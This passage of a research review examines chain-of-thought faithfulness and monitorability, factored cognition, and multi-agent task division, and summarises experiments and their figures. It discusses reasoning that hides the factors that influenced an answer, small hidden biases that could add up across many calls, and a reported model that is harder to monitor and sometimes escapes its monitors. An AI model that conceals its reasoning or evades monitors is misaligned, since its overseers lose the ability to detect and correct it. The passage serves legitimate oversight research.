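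Let p₁ be the share of runs with the right diagnosis when the fact is present, and p₀ the share when it is absent. The fact must have influenced at least this fraction of the right diagnoses:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If the model is right in 50% of runs with the fact and 40% without it, R is 20%, and an adequate chain-of-thought should give the fact as a reason at least that often. For a model with eight billion parameters, R averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry called "query on thyroxine", but the chain-of-thought almost never gave either as a reason.

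These facts seem to have influenced the answer mostly through the written reasoning, perhaps by slightly shifting many steps, none of which mentioned them. To test whether the facts affected the answer separately, after the reasoning was written, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had produced without a given fact and inserted that fact at the point where the model settled on its answer. This had only about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry.

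Bürger and colleagues' result is compatible with METR's. A model needs several steps devoted to a laborious clue to work it out, and they expect the text to be informative in such cases. A patient's sex can affect a judgment without any such steps. The argument from hard tasks therefore holds up fairly well for behaviour that needs sustained thought, but poorly for influences that can bias a judgment without it. The experiments covered only harmless influences and models with at most 31 billion parameters, and it is not yet known whether most kinds of dangerous behaviour are more like the laborious clue or the patient's sex.

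*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a 2025 forum post, argues that hidden nudges might produce some harmful behaviour but would not permit complex scheming. This is plausible for a single chain of thought but less reassuring for an amplified system, because thousands of calls to one model share its biases, and the small effects could add up instead of cancelling out. For example, calls comparing two transit designs might produce a hundred cost estimates, each defensible but slightly too favourable to the same design.

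### Monitoring in 2026

Researchers now often measure monitorability as well as faithfulness. Reasoning is monitorable if a reader can detect a particular behaviour or influence from it. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness by having one model read another's reasoning and answer, then predict the second model's answer to a slightly changed question. The score depends on how much the reasoning improves the prediction. To measure monitorability, the researchers alter the prompt in a way that changes the answer, then test whether a monitor can detect the influence from the reasoning alone.

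Success on one measure does not guarantee success on the other. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied models reasoning about security flaws. Internal measurements gave evidence that the models represented and used relevant information, but a monitor that read the reasoning did no better than always guessing the more common label, even when given the reference answer. In a second study, on hints from an authority, the monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

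In late 2025, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measured whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether it contained everything a person would need to produce the same output. Several leading models did well on these measures on difficult benchmarks. The researchers said the method measured default behaviour and could not replace tests of deliberately evasive models.

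On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that its new flagship model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain-of-thought. The accompanying model card, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, with lower results at most output lengths. OpenAI also found that Astra can sometimes escape its monitors when testers push it to do so. The decline also appears in OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to a passage of the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

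OpenAI added that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, and that it had seen no evidence of reasoning concealed in ordinary-looking text. The announcement therefore shows that developers can't count on reasoning to stay as informative from one model to the next, but not that Astra is less aligned. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit alignment besides reading the chain-of-thought.

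Changes in model architecture could undermine monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run the same layers more than once. Each repetition lets the model take more sequential steps before it has to write anything, which weakens the argument that it needs to write out its reasoning. The experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further.

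Training can also make reasoning less informative. Rewarding only right answers does little to keep a model's text readable, as R1-Zero's mixture of languages suggested. But if developers reward steps that people approve of, a model may learn to write such steps while computing the answer in some other way. This is a problem for process supervision and for any other plan that trains a model on a person's judgment of its steps. Korbak and colleagues do not rule out process supervision, because it might also make models reason more safely. They want developers to measure how much it reduces monitorability and weigh that against the gain.

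The decline may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that substantially restored monitorability in models whose reasoning had become less informative, and also improved monitoring of models that had not been degraded. However, outsiders will find it hard to follow the trend across companies. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI evaluate faithfulness differently.

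### What faithful steps would leave open

If developers solved all these problems and every chain-of-thought became accurate and complete, an overseer of a divided task could find the call where an error or bias entered and see how it spread. This kind of oversight requires readable steps, because without them the overseer could judge only the answers, and amplification is meant for tasks whose answers people can't judge unaided.

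Faithful written steps would still not prove that the model has good aims. A model might estimate the cost of a bridge honestly because it aims to give honest estimates, or because cheating on this estimate would gain it nothing. The written arithmetic would be the same in both cases, and would faithfully show how the model got the figure. The reasoning might reveal the model's aims only on a task where different aims led to different actions.

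Faithfulness also describes the reasoning in a single call, whereas Yudkowsky's objection was about the group. If a group is working towards a goal that none of its members understands, that goal won't appear in accurate accounts of each member's piece. An overseer would have to read many accounts together, probably with the help of other models, whose reasoning would have to be faithful too. Answering subquestions in separate contexts makes the reasoning more faithful on Lanham and colleagues' two tests, but it also gives each call less of the whole task to reason about.

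## Splitting a question into parts that are answered separately

To test factored cognition, a program can send each subquestion to a separate model call whose context excludes the other subquestions. Chain-of-thought reasoning, by contrast, keeps the whole problem in one context.

### Early experiments with GPT-3

The research group EleutherAI wanted preliminary evidence on whether factored cognition could work with a real model. It chose arithmetic because GPT-3 was bad at it. In one task, GPT-3 evaluated nested expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, either immediately or by writing out one simplification at a time. All the steps were in one context, so the step-by-step method was really a form of chain-of-thought.

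The other task used a true tree of calls. The researchers defined a function f, then a function g that uses f twice, then a function h that uses g twice. To find h(1), one call listed the two values of g needed, further calls found those values in the same way, and a final call combined the results. The number of values to find roughly doubles with each level.

| Task | Levels | Correct when answering directly | Correct when working in steps |
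|---|---|---|---|
| Nested expressions | 1 | 15.4% | 66.4% |
| Nested expressions | 2 | 4.4% | 39.5% |
| Nested expressions | 3 | 1.6% | 17.2% |
| Branching functions | 1 | 2.8% | 22.0% |
| Branching functions | 2 | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| Branching functions | 3 | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Splitting helped at every level, but accuracy soon fell too low for the tree to be useful. A right answer at one level depends on two right answers from the level below. If each of those is right 22% of the time, both are right about 5% of the time, which is close to the score at level 2. The prompt may have lowered accuracy further. One published example of the combining step gives f(5) as 5 but then calculates with the correct value, 44, which could teach a model to ignore the numbers it receives.

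EleutherAI also tried MathQA, a set of word problems with five possible answers each. GPT-3 scored between 21% and 22%, about the same as guessing, whether or not its prompt contained worked solutions. Splitting a problem into steps doesn't help if the model can't do the steps, and EleutherAI thought these were still too hard because the model had to work out for itself, for example, that distance is speed multiplied by time.

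### The gap on two-step questions

Ofir Press and colleagues looked at questions where the model could do the pieces. They tested GPT-3 models on questions that combine two facts, mostly about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects. For example, the capital of Hamlet's country is Copenhagen, and a model can find it by recalling that Hamlet's country is Denmark and that Denmark's capital is Copenhagen. They called the share of failures among questions whose parts the model knows the compositionality gap:

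gap = (both parts right, whole question wrong) / (both parts right)

*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press et al., 2022) reports that GPT-3 models gave wrong answers to around 40% of the multi-step questions whose sub-questions they had answered correctly. Chain-of-thought prompting narrowed this gap, and it narrowed further when the model wrote follow-up questions and answered them. This is about the simplest possible support for the decomposability claim.

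Researchers have since looked inside models for the cause. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) explains that a network's lower layers find the linking fact (Denmark), and its upper layers use it to look up the answer. Larger models show stronger signs of completing the first step but hardly improve at the second. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that the upper layers often fail to use the linking fact even when the lower layers have found it. If the model writes "Denmark" down, its next pass has the fact in its input.

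The gap still exists in newer models. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirmed it on a wider set of tasks. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three small models recalled at least 19 of 20 facts for each step but correctly answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. They typically gave the intermediate answer, "Denmark", instead of the final one. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) used questions whose two parts could be in different languages, and found that models answered both parts correctly but failed the whole question in up to 18% of cases.

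These results show that writing down the linking fact helps, but a model can do that in one context. They don't show that hiding the original question from the call that answers each part helps.

### Least-to-most prompting

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues at Google introduced least-to-most prompting in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). The model first breaks a problem into a list of easier ones, following a few worked examples. It then solves them in order, ending with the original problem, and each prompt includes the earlier subproblems and their answers.

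Zhou and colleagues wanted models to solve problems harder than the examples in their prompts. One test, which Wei and colleagues had also used, was to join the last letters of the words in a list. The prompt showed lists of two and three words, and the test lists had four to twelve. With least-to-most prompting, the model starts with its answer for the first two words and extends it one word at a time. With chain-of-thought prompting, it works through the whole list in a single response.

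| Words in the list | Chain-of-thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 69.2% | 88.4% |
| 8 | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| 10 | 39.8% | 76.4% |
| 12 | 31.8% | 74.0% |

A twelve-word list requires eleven joins. If each join succeeds 97.3% of the time, a model would get about 92% of four-word lists right, 83% of eight-word lists and 74% of twelve-word lists, very close to the least-to-most scores. The same calculation for chain-of-thought gives a success rate per join of about 94% on the shortest lists and 90% on the longest. With least-to-most prompting, then, a step seems to be no harder in a long problem than in a short one, as it should be in a good decomposition. Errors still accumulate, and most came from dropping or doubling a letter when joining.

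The difference was larger on SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. On commands that need longer sequences than usual, the best GPT-3 model scored 16.2% with chain-of-thought and 99.7% with least-to-most prompting. Both tasks have an obvious recursive structure, and the researchers did the hardest part of the decomposition themselves by writing examples that showed the model how to use that structure.

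### Anthropic's comparison

Measuring the effect of isolation requires comparing isolated and shared contexts on the same questions. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did this at Anthropic in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, using an assistant with the same base model as Claude 1.3. They compared ordinary chain-of-thought with two kinds of decomposition. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes subquestions and answers them one by one in a single context. In factored decomposition, the model answers each subquestion in a fresh call, without seeing the original question.

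One of their worked examples asks for the maiden name of the wife of the basketball player with the NBA's all-time scoring record. Factored decomposition handles it in three stages:

1. **Decomposition.** A call that sees the whole question writes a list of subquestions, with gaps for answers it doesn't have yet. Which player holds the record? Who is the wife of [answer 1]? What is the maiden name of [answer 2]?
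2. **Answering subquestions.** A fresh call receives only the first subquestion and replies that LeBron James holds the record. The model that wrote the list fills in his name, and another fresh call receives the question "Who is the wife of LeBron James?" The last subquestion asks for the maiden name of Savannah James, and the reply is Brinson.
3. **Recomposition.** A final call sees the original question, the possible answers, and all the subquestions with their replies. It then chooses an answer.

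The instructions state that someone else will answer each subquestion without seeing the original problem, so the model should never write "the teacher", for example, without explaining which teacher it means. The model call that answers a subquestion can return "Unknown" if it lacks the context.

The researchers used 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests. In the few-shot condition, the model saw the same worked examples with the reasoning removed and answered immediately.

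| Test | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (yes-or-no questions that combine facts) | 77.0% | 87.3% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| StrategyQA (questions with unstated steps) | 79.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% | 83.0% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 88.0% | 91.0% | 90.3% | 85.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 74.7% | 78.7% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
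| Average | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |

Factored decomposition improved on immediate answers by only a third as much as chain-of-thought did. It beat few-shot prompting by 2.1 points, or about 25 of the 1,200 questions, and did worse than immediate answers on elementary science. Nearly all the loss relative to chain-of-thought appeared when fresh model calls answered the subquestions. Writing the subquestions caused little of it, since chain-of-thought decomposition scored almost as well as ordinary chain-of-thought.

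The researchers then tested faithfulness by cutting the reasoning short, planting mistakes in it and biasing the prompt, as in the studies by Lanham, Turpin and their colleagues. They biased the prompt either by having the user say they thought a certain wrong answer was correct or by making A the right answer to every worked example.

| Test of faithfulness | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
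|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Change in accuracy when every example's answer is A | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |
| Average change from the two biases | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

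Factored decomposition did best on every row, but the rows are not equally strong evidence for answering subquestions in separate contexts. Most of the improvement on planted mistakes, from 9.6% to 28.7%, came from writing subquestions in a single context. In the comments on *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a forum post about the work, one of the researchers said they had no very compelling explanation for this. A model may be less likely to ignore reasoning written as explicit questions and answers.

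The further improvement under factored decomposition may partly come from its instructions. The prompt for the final call describes the replies as carefully chosen for their accuracy and instructs the model to defer to them entirely. The prompts for the other two methods instruct the model only to give the most likely answer given the reasoning. A model that follows the stronger instruction will change its answer more often when the replies change, even if isolation makes no difference.

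The results on biased prompts are better evidence for isolation, although almost all of that evidence comes from prompts containing the user's suggestion. The pattern of As hardly affected any of the three methods, and the researchers think the apparent gain under factored decomposition is noise. With the suggestion in the prompt, average accuracy dropped to about 65% for chain-of-thought and about 73% for factored decomposition. Factored decomposition was therefore roughly eight points more accurate on these prompts, after being four points less accurate on ordinary questions.

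### Why isolation both helps and hurts

The subquestion "Who is the wife of LeBron James?" doesn't reveal the user's opinion about the final answer, so the opinion can't influence the reply. But the opinion can still influence the call that writes the subquestions and the call that chooses the final answer, because both have it in their context. The final call may also disregard the replies. In their 2023 work for Ought, Reppert and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement, in which the final call receives the reasoning but nothing else that would let it solve the task directly. The answer must then depend on the reasoning, but the final call can't detect when the replies have missed the point of the question.

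Answering subquestions in isolation removes useful context along with bias. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense on their own, got no useful reply, and then asked them again without fixing them. In other cases, the replies supported several of the possible answers. One question was when to watch out for vampires, and the correct choice was that you shouldn't, because vampires aren't real. The model asked about vampire folklore, whether vampires are active at night, and whether the moon affects them. It chose dark places, which none of the replies had mentioned.

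A loss of context can easily look like an improvement in behaviour. In a separate test, users introduced themselves and their beliefs before asking about philosophy, politics or language research. The model disagreed with the user in 4.7% of answers with chain-of-thought and 14.7% with factored decomposition. A model that ignored the user's beliefs would disagree about half the time. Radhakrishnan and colleagues don't count the higher rate as evidence of greater faithfulness, because they think the model had usually failed to write subquestions that would reveal the user's views, and so couldn't go along with them.

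### What this means for amplification

The safety argument for amplification is strongest when nodes are small and isolated. A person can check a short, self-contained question and its answer without reading the whole task. A node given only that question has little information from which to form a hidden plan, and a persuasive message elsewhere in the tree can't reach it unless another node passes it on. The results for suggested answers give this argument some experimental support, since a misleading statement at the top of the task did less damage when fresh model calls handled the intermediate steps.

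The accuracy results are less encouraging for iterated amplification, which needs a group that does better than one copy of the model. A group of isolated calls was slightly more accurate than one call that answered immediately, but less accurate than one call that wrote a chain-of-thought. On these questions, a model trained to copy the group would therefore be less accurate than the original model already is when it writes a chain-of-thought.

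The study is not a fair test of factored cognition, which was meant to let large groups handle tasks that a single call can't. On those tasks, the benefit of dividing the work might outweigh the lost context. Here, every question fitted easily into one context, and the model already got about 80% right without any reasoning. The study does show that answering subquestions in isolation hurts performance even on tasks simple enough to need only a few of them.

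It also gives almost no evidence on the preservation claim. The bias came from the prompt, so removing part of the prompt could remove the bias. If the model itself had an unwanted aim, every fresh call would have it too. Isolating the calls might make it harder for them to coordinate, but it would also make it harder for a call with good aims to detect that it was contributing to something bad, as Yudkowsky had warned.

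Anthropic's researchers called the loss of accuracy an "alignment tax", meaning capability that developers give up for safety. They suggested accepting it only where misalignment would be catastrophic, such as when AI systems do alignment research. They had "very low confidence" that the loss would generalize, since they had tested only one model on four sets of questions. They also thought training a model to decompose questions might reduce the loss.

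### Repairing the steps by hand

At about the same time, Ought was testing whether people could improve decompositions. Reppert and colleagues built programs that used GPT-3 models to answer questions about research papers for Elicit, Ought's research assistant. In their method, iterated decomposition, a developer starts with a simple program, runs it on papers for which people have written correct answers, and traces each failure to the step that caused it. The developer then repairs that step, perhaps by splitting it further or giving it more context, and runs the program again.

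The first version picked the most relevant paragraph of a paper and answered from that paragraph alone. These are its scores, and those of the final version, on papers the developers had set aside for testing:

| Question | Answers tested | First version | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did this clinical trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
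| Which groups did each trial compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Various questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The gains are large, but some of the tests are small. The rise from 25% to 65%, for example, is a rise from five correct descriptions to 13. The changes the developers had to make are at least as informative. The first version wrongly reported 51 times that a paper had no information on whether participants kept to the treatment. Each time, the call that answered the question had received a paragraph without the answer. When the developers supplied the right passages themselves, accuracy rose to 77%.

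The final version chose passages more carefully and could pass on several at once, which accounted for roughly half the improvement on the last four questions in the table. Most of the rest came from showing the model examples of good answers. Neither change broke a question into smaller questions. Some remaining errors came from missing context, such as a paragraph that listed a trial's groups without identifying the trial. Reppert and colleagues tried having a model add the missing background in brackets. With the same method of choosing passages, this raised accuracy on experiments from 55% to 65%, but lowered it from 78% to 75% on groups and from 61% to 54% on keeping to the treatment, where the additions mostly distracted the model.

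The placebo question shows why a decomposition shouldn't be given credit just because it resembles good reasoning. The developers copied their own way of reading a paper, so the program listed the groups in the trial, described each one, asked whether any had received a placebo, and checked whether participants could tell. Separately, it asked about every paragraph and combined the answers. The traces showed that almost all the improvement came from this paragraph-by-paragraph search. A simple rule that looked for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94%, four points lower than the full program, though it was very poor at describing the placebo.

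Iterated decomposition is closer to Christiano's scheme than most work on prompting is, because a person decides how to divide the task and can inspect every step. But the developers always had the right answers, which let them see where the program had failed. Nobody has such answers for the tasks that amplification is meant for. Reppert and colleagues hoped that models would eventually diagnose and repair the failures themselves. They also expected that, without better tools, training on final results would "eventually crush" methods that supervise each step. The success of reasoning models trained on checkable answers fits that prediction.

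### Has the cost of isolation shrunk?

Stronger models should be better at writing subquestions that make sense by themselves. They also know more, so their answers are less likely to be wrong. But they can often answer the whole question without help, which leaves less for decomposition to add. Chain-of-thought and factored decomposition differed by 4.2 points in 2023, and there is no established figure for the gap in today's models.

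Examples from *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) show that splitting a question can correct an error or introduce one. When asked for the date the world's largest coffeehouse chain opened its first location, GPT-5.1 was off by one day. It gave the right date, 30 March 1971, when it first identified the chain as Starbucks and then answered a separate question about the opening. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named the Wilshire Grand Center when asked for the tallest building in the state that contains Yosemite National Park. When the question was split, it identified the state as California but then wrongly named Salesforce Tower, because splitting could not supply the missing knowledge.

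The paper's full title adds that decomposition helps models say "I don't know". A developer could treat disagreement between the direct and decomposed answers as a warning, since a model that knows an answer well should reach it either way. Decomposition could then be useful for checking answers even where it no longer improves them.

Splitting can also change what a question means. *Atom of Thoughts for Markov LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives the example of whether Cypress and Ajuga are both genera, which are groups of related species. The expected answer is no. The decomposed version has one subquestion about Cypress and another about Ajuga, and the model answers yes to both. The text about cypresses mentions a genus called *Cupressus*, which may have misled the model. The combining step could not correct the error because its conclusion follows from the two replies.

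Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* that even a subproblem answered in isolation may depend on a factor that the reasoning never mentions. They describe an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman even when the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, but its explanations never gave gender as a reason. Asking in a fresh context whether a compassionate 54-year-old man would make a good nurse would still reveal his gender. Telling a model to make every subquestion self-contained could even encourage it to include such details.

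Luo and colleagues instead have a model answer a question and explain its answer, then have a second model delete the parts of the question that the explanation didn't credit. The first model then answers the shortened question in a fresh context. They tested this on questions where a user's stated preference had changed the answer, and measured the correlation between each part's real influence and how often the explanation credited it. The correlation rose from 0.274 to 0.873 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.335 to 0.924 for Gemma-4-12B, two small open models. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion raised it only to 0.475 and 0.574.

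This keeps more useful context than factored decomposition, but it depends on the explanation to show which context is useful. In Bürger and colleagues' thyroid cases, models reached the right diagnosis partly because of facts that their reasoning never cited as evidence. Deleting those facts would presumably have made the diagnoses worse, even though the explanations would have been more complete.

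More basically, dividing a hard problem may be no easier than solving it. Iterated amplification assumes that it is easier and that errors won't build up, and *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists both assumptions as unproven. In the experiments with the clearest gains, people did much of the dividing, either by writing examples of how to split the problem or by repairing the program until it worked. Radhakrishnan and colleagues left more of the dividing to the model, though they too revised their worked examples to correct the failures they saw.

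## Dividing long tasks among many calls to a model

In July 2023, Christiano argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that building AI systems out of many calls to a language model is an unusually safe way to make them more capable. He was discussing agents in which each call solves a task that people can understand and passes on its result in a form they can read. Such an agent can reach a given level of ability with a weaker underlying model, and people have more places to inspect or correct its work. He added that this approach was close to what he had proposed in 2016. The argument is useful only if dividing tasks makes systems more capable, which one reader doubted.

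### A challenge to name one task

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, commented that dividing tasks in ways people understand hardly improved language models' performance on anything. AutoGPT, a popular program that had GPT-4 set itself subtasks and attempt them, did not really work.

Christiano replied that chain-of-thought, simple decompositions and the use of human tools already mattered for performance. He said more elaborate agents had added little so far, but he expected them to become important soon if trends continued. Habryka then distinguished good prompting from true factored cognition, in which a separate process solves a subproblem and reports back to a higher one. He had been looking for a task where such delegation beat a good prompt, but knew of none that wasn't extremely contrived.

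Christiano gave about a 50% chance that decomposition with hidden context would obviously improve performance, about as much as chain-of-thought does. He had no strong view about complex decompositions, except where context length was a serious limitation.

Another participant suggested Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code. Its developers had removed its components one at a time and found that they mattered. Habryka accepted it as a good example but suspected that such elaborate structures mostly compensate for a lack of access to the model. A company like OpenAI could train the model on the task with reinforcement learning and would then need much less structure around it.

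### More agents and more tokens

In 2025, Anthropic described a more ordinary use of delegation, a system that researches questions for users. A lead agent, Claude Opus 4, splits the question into parts, and agents running a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, research the parts at the same time, each in its own context window. On Anthropic's internal evaluation, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to find every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The system divided the search among its agents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

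This task is realistic. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, had preferred one carefully written prompt for much the same reasons as Habryka, but he wrote on his blog that Anthropic's account had changed his mind.

But the system did more work than the single agent, in addition to dividing the task. Anthropic says such systems succeed "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". According to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*, they use about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and are less effective on tightly interdependent work such as programming. A single agent given the same number of tokens could search for longer or make several attempts, which might close part of the gap.

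For Christiano's purposes, a group of copies that does better than one copy counts as amplification even if it uses more compute. Habryka wanted to know whether delegation itself helps, which requires comparing the group with a single copy that uses roughly the same amount of compute.

### A prompt that the main call never reads

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) presents a system that closely resembles the most general arrangement in Christiano's 2016 sketch, where an external memory holds the task and the leader receives only its location. A program stores the user's entire prompt as a variable in a Python session. The main call, or root, receives the prompt's length, a short sample from its beginning, and instructions for reading parts of it. The root then writes code to search the text, split it, and call a language model on any piece.

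These calls can run inside a loop, so a few lines of code can start thousands of them. In many earlier systems, the lead agent had to write out each assignment in words, which limited it to a few. After each round, the root receives only the beginning of its code's printed output, so it has to keep long results in variables. The final answer can also be a variable, so it can be longer than the model could write in a single response.

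In the main experiments, the root was GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, and the smaller GPT-5-mini handled the calls beneath it. There were four tests:

- **CodeQA** has multiple-choice questions about collections of software code, up to 4.2 million tokens long.
- **BrowseComp-Plus** has questions that require combining several documents out of 1,000, or 6 to 11 million tokens in total.
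- **OOLONG** requires a system to classify nearly every line of a 131,000-token text by its meaning, then combine the results.
- **OOLONG-Pairs**, which the researchers made themselves, requires a system to consider nearly every pair of entries in a text of 32,000 tokens.

Scores are out of 100, and the dollar figures are average costs per task where the researchers reported them.

| System | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
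|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the text in its prompt | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive system without delegation | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| One level of delegation | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Three levels of delegation | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

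The top row is a weak baseline for the first two tests, because the text often or always exceeded GPT-5's context window. The row without delegation is a more useful comparison, because the root can still examine the text with code but can't call another model. On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, code access alone produced most of the improvement, and the coding agent did slightly better than the recursive system with three levels. Delegation adds little when the answer depends on a few passages that a program can find.

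OOLONG is different because a system has to read the whole text. The text fits into GPT-5's context window, yet GPT-5 scored only 44 when it read the text directly. Using code to examine the text without delegation lowered the score to 36, while adding one level of delegation raised it to 56. In runs with another model, Qwen3-Coder, Zhang and colleagues saw that delegation helped because separate calls could judge the meaning of each line, while the root alone had to guess from keywords.

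Greater spending doesn't explain this gain. One level of delegation cost six cents more per task than no delegation on OOLONG, and less than half as much on OOLONG-Pairs. This only approximates a comparison at equal computation, because the researchers reported costs instead of fixing them, and the calls below the root went to a cheaper model. Costs also varied widely between runs, and the two tests have only 50 and 20 tasks.

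The largest gain came on a test that Habryka might well call contrived, because the researchers designed it so that the work grows with the square of the text's length. A list of 1,000 entries, for example, has 499,500 pairs. OOLONG is harder to dismiss, because other researchers made it and because plenty of office work means reading every item and counting. OOLONG also falls under the exception Christiano had made for long contexts. On texts longer than about 16,000 tokens, the recursive system consistently beat GPT-5 alone.

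The OOLONG result is better evidence for factored cognition than Anthropic's 2023 study of question decomposition, where answering subquestions in isolation lowered accuracy. On OOLONG, the calls can classify lines separately with very little loss.

Delegation helped less when the model was less reliable. With Qwen3-Coder in every role, the CodeQA score fell from 66 without delegation to 56 with one level of delegation and 44 with three. The model often wrote code with syntax errors, and with deeper recursion the lower-level calls also wrote faulty code. However, its BrowseComp-Plus score rose from 46 to 68.7 with three levels.

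### Who finds the right way to divide the task

On these four tests, the root had to decide how to split the text. Zhang and colleagues also tried a smaller version of LongCoT, the benchmark of long problems made of manageable steps, and there they compared the root's own plans with hints from people. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| System | All | Maths | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
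|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Recursive system | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Recursive system with hints on how to divide the problem | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

The overall score hides large drops in maths and computer science. When GPT-5.2 had to work out how to divide the problems itself, it solved about a fifth as many maths problems and about a quarter as many computer science problems as it did alone. With the hints, it mapped out how the subproblems depended on one another, solved them in order, and did better than GPT-5.2 alone in every subject. The gains in logic and chess are hard to attribute to delegation, because the recursive system could also run code, which is very good for tracking a chessboard.

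In maths and computer science, the people who wrote the hints supplied a crucial part of the solution. Least-to-most prompting and Ought's repaired programs benefited from human help in the same way. Iterated amplification allows such help, but people can give good hints only for problems whose structure they already understand.

Models can learn some of this skill. Adding examples of earlier runs to the root's instructions improved its first attempt at dividing the text and its final score, even when the examples came from unrelated tasks. Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,000 successful runs by Qwen3-Coder. Its scores on the four main tests rose by a median of 28%, and it ran more than three times faster because it made fewer mistakes. In another experiment, reinforcement learning on 64,000-token texts improved an even smaller model's performance on million-token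 texts.

Training a small model on another model's runs is a form of distillation, but the small model still has to make all the calls. Similarly, the models that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning still have to write out their own reasoning.

With reinforcement learning on delegation, a model can learn by trial and error how to divide a task, which combines the approaches that Christiano and Habryka had contrasted. Christiano expected models trained on final results to keep breaking tasks into pieces that people can understand, but Habryka expected the code that models write for subproblems to become less readable. These experiments did not measure readability.

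### How errors accumulate

Errors accumulate in a divided task as they do in a long chain of thought. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. For a thousand steps at 99% reliability, that is about 0.004%.

But division makes the errors easier to correct, because a program can ask for each step several times. If three independent calls vote and two agreeing votes decide, a step succeeds with probability

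p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At 99% reliability this is 99.97%, and a thousand steps all succeed about 74% of the time.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, use a better rule. Their system goes on asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the calls choose between the right answer and a single wrong one, the right answer wins with probability

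pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With a lead of three votes and 99% reliability, this rule makes about one mistake per million steps. It needs only about 3.06 calls per step on average, because most steps end after three votes that agree and the extra calls go to the few that don't. The chances of completing the whole task at 99% reliability are:

| Steps | One call per step | Majority of three | Lead of three votes |
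|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 74% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 5% | 99.0% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 36% |

At 99.9% reliability, the last figure in the table rises from 36% to 99.9%.

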